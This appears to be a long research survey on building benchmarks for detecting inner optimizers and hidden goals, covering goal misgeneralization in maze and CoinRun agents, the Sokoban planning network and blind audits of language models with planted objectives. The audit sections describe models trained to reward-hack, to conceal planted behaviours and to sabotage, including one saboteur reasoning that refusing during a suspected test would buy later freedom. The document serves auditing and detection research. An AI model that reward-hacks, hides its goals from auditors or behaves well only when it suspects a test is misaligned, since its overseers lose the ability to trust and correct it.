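Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, accept that transformers may perform regression in context but object that this "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". They offer their Sokoban-playing network as an agentic example. The objection has some force, because inner optimizers are mainly a concern when they act on the world to reach a goal. A regression network's predictions do not influence the data it receives next, so minimising the wrong error only makes its predictions worse.

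A defender can reply that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* does not require agency, since searching over outputs is enough. Agency may also be unnecessary for testing detectors. A tool meant to recover inner objectives should be able to recover a squared error, and failure on such a simple case would be informative.

The search requirement is harder for the defender to meet. In the running example, the weights 0, 1.0 and 1.5 have errors of 10, 2.5 and 0.625. The attention layers do not need these errors, since the slope is enough to improve the weight. They also do not generate several weights and choose the best one. A detector that looks for options, scores and a choice between them could reasonably reject the network, even though the network reduces a known error step by step. A benchmark could avoid penalising either verdict by listing such networks as optimizers without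 search.

### Transformers that choose their own evidence

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) studies in-context learning in a setting closer to agency. A transformer must identify a hidden target among four possibilities, and it can call any of six tools before it answers. Each call returns a noisy clue but reduces the reward for a correct answer. The prompt states how reliable each tool is, and these probabilities change from task to task, so a fixed sequence of calls would not work well.

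The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly with Bayes dynamic programming, which evaluates every possible series of clues and later choices. A simpler algorithm, the knowledge gradient, scores a tool only by how much it would improve an answer given immediately after the tool is used.

A simplified version of the task without costs shows the difference. The targets are A0, A1, B0 and B1, all equally likely, and the agent may make two calls. The letter tool names the target's letter correctly 90% of the time. Each letter also has a digit tool, which reveals the digit if the target has that letter and otherwise returns a random digit. After one call, the agent can answer correctly 45% of the time with the letter tool and 50% with a digit tool, so the knowledge gradient starts with a digit tool. But an agent that starts with the letter tool can then call the matching digit tool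 and be right 90% of the time, compared with at most 67.5% for an agent that starts with a digit tool.

Wu and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer by reinforcement learning with different rewards, without showing it the correct actions. An outcome reward came only at the end, for a correct answer, and shrank as the total cost of the calls rose. A one-step process reward scored each call by the immediate progress it brought. The researchers compared the networks with the candidate algorithms on 1,024 situations, collected in advance, in which Bayes dynamic programming and the knowledge gradient clearly favour different actions. The network trained on the outcome reward agreed with Bayes dynamic programming in 88.7% of them and with the knowledge gradient in 8.1%. The network trained on the process reward agreed with them in 11.4% and 86.5%, respectively.

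Intermediate rewards did not by themselves make the network short-sighted. When trained with a process reward designed to leave the best actions unchanged, the network reached 87.9% agreement with Bayes dynamic programming.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the credit discount, which sets how much later progress counts towards the current action. The knowledge gradient's choices are optimal at a discount of 0, where only immediate progress counts, and Bayes dynamic programming's choices are optimal at 1, where all later progress counts in full. The last column of the table compares action probabilities on a separate, broader set of situations and includes a planner that looks two calls ahead.

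| Credit discount | Agreement with Bayes dynamic programming | Agreement with knowledge gradient | Closest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 90.5% | Knowledge gradient |
| 0.5 | 21.0% | 72.1% | Knowledge gradient |
| 0.7 | 49.0% | 42.4% | Two-call planner |
| 0.85 | 76.7% | 17.5% | Two-call planner |
| 0.95 | 87.8% | 8.8% | Bayes dynamic programming |
| 1 | 87.9% | 8.8% | Bayes dynamic programming |

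An experimenter can thus use the training reward to move a policy from one algorithm towards another. The middle rows also show that the closest match depends on which candidate algorithms are compared. Without the two-call planner, the network at 0.7 would have been closest to the knowledge gradient and the one at 0.85 to Bayes dynamic programming.

A change to the prompt distinguished the network trained on outcomes from the one trained on immediate progress. Probes for their beliefs about the target would not have done so, because the beliefs were about equally easy to read from both. Raising the number of remaining calls from two to four, while keeping the evidence and the currently available actions the same, changed the outcome-trained network's behaviour by 0.187 on a scale from 0 (identical action probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). This was close to the 0.204 for Bayes dynamic programming,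 while the other network's behaviour changed by only 0.021. The result is good evidence that the outcome-trained network's choices take later calls into account, and the test requires no access to its activations.

The contrast persisted when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on written descriptions of the same tasks. The outcome-trained model matched Bayes dynamic programming less closely, at a distance of 0.131 compared with 0.043 for the small transformer.

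The study partly answers the objection about agency, since these networks choose actions that determine what they learn next. But their mechanism is not known in the detail that makes the regression networks attractive. Wu and colleagues state that finding the closest candidate does not identify a unique internal algorithm.

They also trained transformers to imitate known algorithms, including Bayes dynamic programming and Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error. The imitators of these two came within 0.02 of the originals' action probabilities. On tasks longer than those in training, the distance grew by 0.013 for Bayes dynamic programming and 0.051 for Q-learning. Linear probes could read the algorithms' intermediate quantities from the networks, but training had constrained only their actions, so such an imitator would need something like the interchange training used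 to build InterpBench before it could serve as ground truth for a mechanism.

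## Training agents on a goal that coincides with a proxy

An experimenter can also let ordinary training determine the inner objective, by making two targets coincide while the agent learns and separating them at test, like the door and the coin in the corridor. If the agent then competently pursues the proxy, it shows what *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls goal misgeneralization.

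The case for testing detectors on such agents is that they acquire their goals in roughly the way people fear, through ordinary training on the right reward. A detector that works on a compiled planner might still miss a goal that training has spread across a network's weights, with no module labelled "reward".

The drawback is that the experimenter no longer knows which goal the network learned, only which goals would have earned the reward in training. The network also may not contain an inner optimizer. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without one and that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

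### Working out what an agent learned

In one experiment, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it had learned to move right or to reach the end wall, they made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it in all 114 trials, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

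The same network also contained evidence of a different goal. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which one output (the actor) picks moves and another (the critic) estimates future reward to guide training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to those values. As with the MuZero agent in the corridor, the goal a detector found would depend on which part of the agent it examined.

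In another experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this explanation was incomplete, partly because shrinking the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time.

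They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. This is probably because the network receives an image as three grids of red, green and blue intensity, and yellow shows up in both the red and green grids. Some agents seem to have learned to find the line in the red grid and others in the green one.

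In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The learned target was thus largely "something bright in this grid". An experimenter who tested only "yellow" and "line" would have missed this. Agents can also learn rarer targets. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

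### A maze agent with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in some mazes reached neither.

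To find out what determined the choice, Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features, was right 82.4% of the time using three distances:

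- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

In each case, a longer distance made the agent less likely to go to the cheese. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because an efficient planner's choice should depend on the length of the route, not on distance through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese helps trigger the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is modest, since the regression was still 81.7% accurate without that feature. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the feature had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them.

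The maze agent has been described as pursuing several goals that depend on context. A single objective with two rewards could also produce some switching between targets. Suppose reaching the corner is worth 1, reaching the cheese is worth 0.5, and the discount is 0.9. A corner ten steps away is then worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. A planner would choose cheese two steps away, worth 0.45, but not cheese five steps away, worth 0.33. The planner's choice should also depend on its distance from the corner. In the maze agent, however, the distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the choice no better than always guessing "cheese". This counts against the simple two-reward account, though a more complicated single objective might still fit.

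Either way, the answer key would have to record which target the agent pursues in which mazes. A detector that reported only "cheese" or only "corner" would deserve partial credit.

### Redirecting the maze agent

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of number grids called channels. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each 16 × 16. Mini and colleagues inspected them visually and found 11 whose high values tracked the cheese's location. They tested these 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

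A broader test gave weaker results. It applied the same kind of swap to one channel at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the agent's moves changed, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's position, the first figure should be close to zero. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They also note that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

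They could nevertheless often steer the agent towards a chosen part of the maze by setting the one corresponding activation in channel 55 to 5.5. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. At 0.695 per move, the agent would have only about a 2.6% chance of following a ten-step route without deviating, although it might still arrive by a detour.

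Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

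These edits may not have changed the agent's objective. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the edit to channel 55 may work like showing the agent cheese that isn't there. The edits show that the network uses information about where the cheese is, but not which part of the network determines whether the agent pursues the cheese or the corner. A detector would need to find that part to recover the whole objective.

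### Predicting the goal from the training history

An experimenter who could predict an agent's learned goal from its training data would partly know what a detection method should find. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to make such predictions for agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

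The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a more reliable preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Shape influenced the agents more than colour on average, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment had suggested. But the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. A cross had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

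Agents also continued to value features of their first target after training on a second one. When both targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the feature that was new. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that simulates training using ten numbers per agent instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. In the simplest case, where these numbers start at zero and training on a goal g runs to completion, the model gives another object o the value

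$$V(o)=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{o^{\top}M\,g}{g^{\top}M\,g}$$

Here o and g are lists with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for the rest. The table M records how strongly training on one feature carries over to another, and τ is a constant, fitted at about 0.70. With the published values of M, training on a red cross gives the red cross a value of 1.43, a blue cross 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer the blue cross to the red ring.

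The formula also suggests why a shared feature interferes with learning a new one. In the model, training stops raising a goal's value once it reaches 1/τ, or 1.43. Training on a red diamond already gives a red cross a value of 0.60, so the second stage only has to add 0.83.

To fit the full model, Brown and Young added 190 agents trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. The model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, compared with 77.28% for a version that considered only the last training stage and 87.10% for one that included every stage but ignored their order. Earlier training stages therefore matter a good deal, though the order of the stages makes little difference on average. The full model fitted held-out agents almost as well as those used to set its parameters.

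This is accurate enough to help an experimenter choose training sequences, but not to replace testing the finished agent. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. That seems reasonable for averages, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that retraining an individual agent could change its preference.

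### Showing an agent its reward

An agent might also learn to pursue a reward signal that it can observe. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) proposed testing this by including the reward from the previous step in the agent's input, then altering the displayed reward during testing. The agent would need some memory to track its rewards. He suggested comparing it with an agent that receives no reward input, and with one whose input includes the reward each action would bring.

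Suppose an agent earns a reward for each red object it collects during training, but during testing the display shows a reward only for blue ones. If the agent has stored the original goal in its weights, it should keep collecting red objects, although the unfamiliar signal may disrupt it so that it collects neither color well. If it pursues whatever reward the display shows, it should switch to blue objects. A brief search in October 2026 found no report of this experiment.

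The maze agent would be unsuitable because its only reward ends the episode, so the agent would never get to act on the display. The experiment would need a task with several rewards per episode. The displayed reward would also become another candidate for the goal the agent learned, since it matches the intended goal throughout training.

### Turning such an agent into a benchmark item

The experimenter should choose the behavioural tests before training, because it is easy to find a goal that fits an agent's behaviour afterwards. The tests should cover less obvious candidate goals, as the permeable wall and the green line did, and allow for objects reached by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

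Measuring how much the learned goal varies requires training with several seeds, which can also improve the benchmark. If one agent finds lines in the red grid and another in the green grid after the same kind of training, a detector cannot identify both goals correctly from the training task alone. Training several agents is practical in the simplified maze, where each takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

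Evidence of planning is harder to get. In one maze shown by Mini and colleagues, lengthening the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances made the agent far less likely to go there. The network therefore responds to something about the route, but it might recognise winding passages without comparing plans. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* studies small transformers that learn to find shortest paths. Search may be easier to identify in these models because researchers understand such problems and their solutions well. Researchers can use an agent with a proxy goal to test whether a detector recovers its target, but until someone finds internal evidence of search in such an agent, they should record whether it contains an inner optimizer as unknown.

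## Language models with planted hidden goals and the audits that test them

Researchers who work with language models often choose a goal, train a model to have it, and then test detection methods with a blind audit. They therefore know the intended goal from the start, whereas with agents that pick up proxy goals in ordinary training, the experimenter has to work out afterwards which goal each agent learned. In a blind audit, one group plants a goal or a habit in a model, and a second group or an automated investigator examines the model without knowing what was planted. The first group then compares the auditors' final answer with what it planted.

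It matters that the auditors don't know the goal, because evidence for a known goal is easy to find. Someone who knows that a model tends to put chocolate in recipes may count a tool as successful because its output mentions food. An auditor who doesn't know has to pick the right goal out of everything the model might be pursuing, as does anyone examining a model whose goal nobody planted.

### A hidden goal and its open replication

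*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early audit of this kind, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four human teams searched a language model for a hidden reward-hacking objective, a goal of scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward, and three found it. Such audits need skilled people, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model that Anthropic researchers later released for others to audit. The researchers started from Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B and trained it on invented documents about some 50 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models favour, for example, answers that recommend films or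 give a country's population in brackets. The researchers then sampled several answers to each of many ordinary prompts and trained the model to prefer those that exploited the most biases.

To test whether the model had learned more than a list of habits, the researchers kept five biases out of this second stage and later gave the model 100 prompts for each. The second stage made the model exploit these five biases more often too, although it had only been trained on descriptions of them. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

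In this project and in AuditBench, the researchers also trained the models not to admit to the planted behaviour. After this training, an automated interrogator got almost no admissions from the replicated model. Two indirect methods that had been of some use on the original model also failed. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other had it continue a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits.

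A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features. Among the 20 most active, one responded when the model cited a population, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, and it also responded to the planted documents. This suggests that very different quirks share a mechanism. But in the original Llama the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor would not have connected its usual meaning to reward models. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

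*Diff Mining* (2026) found another lead by comparing a fine-tuned model's word probabilities with those of the model it came from. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), each of which belongs to one of the planted biases. An auditor would still have to work out what connects them.

### The 56 models of AuditBench

A method that works on one model may fail on others, so AuditBench has 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another slants policy discussions towards Russia's interests. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

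Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the transcript models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the document models on 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Each kind comes in two versions, one more resistant to questioning.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chats with the target and in most settings has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess is right. Each setting has 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 models.

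| What the investigator has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a general-purpose automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

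The three best tools were no better than chat alone when the investigator had to write its own prompts, partly because investigators often did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never used it.

Tools that read or alter activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On the less resistant document models, five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on the less resistant transcript models, and they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 percentage points on the more resistant models of both kinds. For a document model that argues against AI regulation, adding a sparse autoencoder raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. However, the researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, and text continuation with a helper model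 succeeded in 15 runs.

A tool can score low even when it finds relevant evidence. One model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the right topic, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think investigators may make better use of such evidence as they become more capable.

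Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the less resistant document models and 22.2% on the more resistant transcript models. With text continuation using a helper model, they succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document models, but this tool helped much less on transcript models. The document models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text may partly recover the training documents. That would not work for a goal that arose without any documents describing it.

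*The Model Organism Lottery* found a similar dependence on the training method, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make their models unusually easy to audit. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore recommends judging a planted model by several measures of realism as well as by its target behaviour. In its experiments, such measures correlated with the models' audit results, though this does not show causation.

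Tools that succeed on planted behaviours may also fail on behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three activation-reading tools that had helped in earlier audits. An AI predictor had to judge whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misstated the range of a function's outputs, and renaming the function's parameters almost eliminated the error. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a planted habit, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of earlier audits. They are still discouraging for anyone who hopes to read an objective from activations,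 because attributing an objective to a model is a claim about what causes its choices.

### Checking that the models match their labels

A blind audit can be scored correctly only if each model really has the behaviour planted in it. To check this for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran every model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and all of the models showed it more strongly than the original Llama. They also released smaller companion models based on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 of these, all given their behaviours by training on transcripts, to find clear cases for testing a detection method.

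They preregistered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them before the test. A model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed. The six that failed had these labels:

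- flattering users
- agreeing with users who are wrong
- promoting itself
- favouring Russia's interests
- writing reward functions that an AI could exploit
- hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data

A failure does not prove that the training planted nothing. A planted model that flattered users in 90% of its answers would fail the second criterion if ordinary Qwen did so in 80%. The Russian loyalty is labeled as a subtle preference, but the judge was told to score a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion as 0, so it might have missed a slight slant. The result also applies only to the smaller transcript models, not to the Llama models behind AuditBench's main results.

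Even so, a detector that found nothing unusual in one of these six models might be right, but it would be scored as wrong against the labels. Before using a label as ground truth, researchers should measure whether that model shows the behaviour and whether an ordinary model does too.

Kane and colleagues then tried their method on the seven models that passed. The method trains a small share of the adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model with a related tendency will learn the behaviour faster. When an intermediate share was trained, all seven planted models learned it more readily than ordinary Qwen. Choosing the models by fixed criteria prevented the researchers from dropping inconvenient ones later, but the result does not show how well the method works on fainter behaviours. The auditor must also guess roughly what the behaviour is.

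Preregistration is especially useful here because the measured rate of a behaviour can depend on details of the test, so an experimenter who chose the set-up after seeing the results could make the same model pass or fail. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) measured reward hacking on a scale from 1 to 10 using Petri, in which one model invents scenarios to test another and further models score the results. For one combination of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's earlier benchmark runs. Across the combinations tested, a summary of the benchmark, without any records, accounted for most of the increase. In another combination, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on.

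### Audits that include harmless models

In AuditBench, an investigator tries to identify a model's planted behaviour, and all 56 models have one. The scores measure how often the investigator names the behaviour correctly, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. This false-alarm rate matters a great deal if few models have hidden goals, because false alarms could outnumber real finds.

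Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, allowed their auditor to conclude that a model had no hidden behaviour. They also questioned a Llama model with no planted behaviour. When pressed to name a goal, the Llama model often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. A judge matched 9% of its answers to AuditBench's label for emotional bonding and 6.5% to the label for self-promotion. Questioning can also miss behaviour that was planted. Transcript models rarely describe their planted behaviour, even before they are trained not to admit it, and Prasanna and colleagues suspect that they lack the self-knowledge to do so.

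In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind audit at Anthropic that included harmless models from the start. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Two other models had no sabotage training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models.

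The auditor classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in 10 if he knew that there were three saboteurs. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The automated agent's summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it didn't stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in various ways. One of the harmless models, acting as a monitor, even filed a plainly false report.

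The ordinary public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less than either the saboteurs or the harmless models, so the scores alone would have distinguished both groups from it. Negative controls should therefore share a planted model's incidental peculiarities, just as the corridor's lookup-table network should go through the same training as the planner.

### What inner optimizers can borrow from these audits

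Much of this design would work for inner optimizers. An experimenter could give auditors the corridor's door planner, coin planner and lookup-table control without saying which is which. The auditors would report whether each one contains a planner, where it is and what it targets, and the experimenter would set the scoring rules before they began. With only two possible targets, auditors could too easily guess the right one. A serious benchmark would need many targets, as AuditBench has, and more than one way of planting each.

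The planted language models are less useful for testing methods that detect mesa-optimizers, because nobody has shown that their planted behaviours come from internal search rather than habitual, learned responses. An AuditBench label therefore provides something like a target, but doesn't establish whether the model contains an optimizer or where one would be.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three objectives planted in each of two models, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand. Suppressing the features tied to each objective eliminated the planted behaviour when the suppression was strong enough. The behaviour evidently depended on those features, but this doesn't establish whether the model was planning towards a goal or acting out of habit, since suppression would stop the behaviour in either case.

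The replicated reward-hacking model comes closer to having an inner objective. It extended its behaviour to biases it had only seen described in documents, which is consistent with aiming for whatever reward models score highly. But it might instead have learned to do whatever the documents mention. An experimenter could test this by training it on new documents that describe reward models as now penalising film recommendations. A model that aims for high scores should stop recommending films, while one with a fixed habit might continue. Even a model that stopped could be applying a stored rule, "do what reward models are said to score highly", without any search, just as a corridor network can follow the rule "step towards the door".

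One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs compared options in its written reasoning. Under pressure to release a model without authorisation, it wrote that doing so could cause a security incident, but that if the request was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. This resembles a search, with two options and a goal by which to judge them. But the saboteur's training documents described a Claude that decides to sabotage Anthropic, so it may have been writing in character. The transcript also does not show that the comparison determined the refusal. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the comparison so that releasing the model clearly served the goal better, and checking whether the decision changed.

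## The Sokoban network: a trained planner whose workings are partly known

Researchers know the intended goal of the planted language models but not the mechanism. They have worked out a good part of how a small network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban chooses its moves, although nobody planted a planner in it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) released this network as a model organism in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, hoping it would help others study how to identify a model's goal.

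Like the agents that learned proxy goals, this network developed its workings through ordinary training, so they may not resemble anything a designer would build. But the ground truth about those workings has to come from reverse engineering with probes, ablations and edits to activations, the same methods a benchmark is supposed to test. If these methods share an error, it could go unnoticed.

### The game and the network

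In Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares are all wall. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

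Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the network's design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to find out whether planning could arise without a built-in planning module. Their network solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion training steps. A value iteration network, which has such a module, solved 56%.

The network is convolutional and also recurrent, meaning it carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The hidden state has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square of the board. At every step of the game, the network runs through its three layers in order three times. Each pass is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network computes nine layers before each move. A final stage turns the result into a move and an estimate of future reward. The network has about 1.29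 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Each channel has the same layout as the board, so a researcher can view it as a map. Few networks are this easy to read, and a detector that succeeds here may depend on the shared layout.

### Better play with more time

Guez and colleagues used behavioural tests for planning and avoided a definition that depends on a network's internals. One test was whether the agent plays better when it has more time, which the experimenter provides by showing the network the opening position several times before letting it move. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, six such thinking steps raised the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium-difficulty levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels.

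The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. When the network ran without thinking steps on levels it solved only with them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, usually starting within the first five steps of a level. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The 2024 study also trained versions of the network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their circling steps with standing still, which suggests that they were circling to gain time to think. A six-step detour reduces the total reward by 0.6 and completing a level adds 10, so, ignoring discounting and the other rewards, the detour increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than six percentage points.

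None of this proves that the network compares plans. Extra ticks might simply let it extract more information from the position, as a deeper network would, and then follow a good heuristic. Ruling that out requires examining what changes inside the network during those ticks.

### Reading and rewriting future moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained network of the same design. They counted a network as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

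They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it again and from which side, and whether a box will leave it again and in which direction. The probe for a square received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds there. Probes that received the board itself did far worse, which is evidence that the original probes were reading the network's solution rather than solving the puzzle themselves. When the network had five thinking steps, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, so at least some of the additional computation goes into the plan.

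To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels for the agent's path and 200 for a box's path, each with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They edited its activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and the chosen direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time for agent paths and 80.6% for box paths. To check whether any large disturbance would push the agent off its usual route, they also made edits of similar size in random directions, which produced the long route 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. In the first layer, the result for boxes was less convincing, at 56.2% for the probe-based edits and 31.5% for the random ones.

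Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on difficult standard levels. Their edits redirected a box in 82.5% of cases and the agent in 20.7%. These are best-case figures, in which a case counts as a success if the edit can produce at least one alternative direction that doesn't obviously ruin the level. The averages over individual edits were 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent.

That study found that the network forms a plan that influences its behaviour, but found no sign that it scores alternative plans. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

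### How a path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same network and read its plan from individual channels, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by eye and classified 59 as path channels. Twenty of these store box movements, ten store agent movements and 29 mix several directions. In a "box right" channel, for example, activation is strong at a square if the network plans to push a box right from there.

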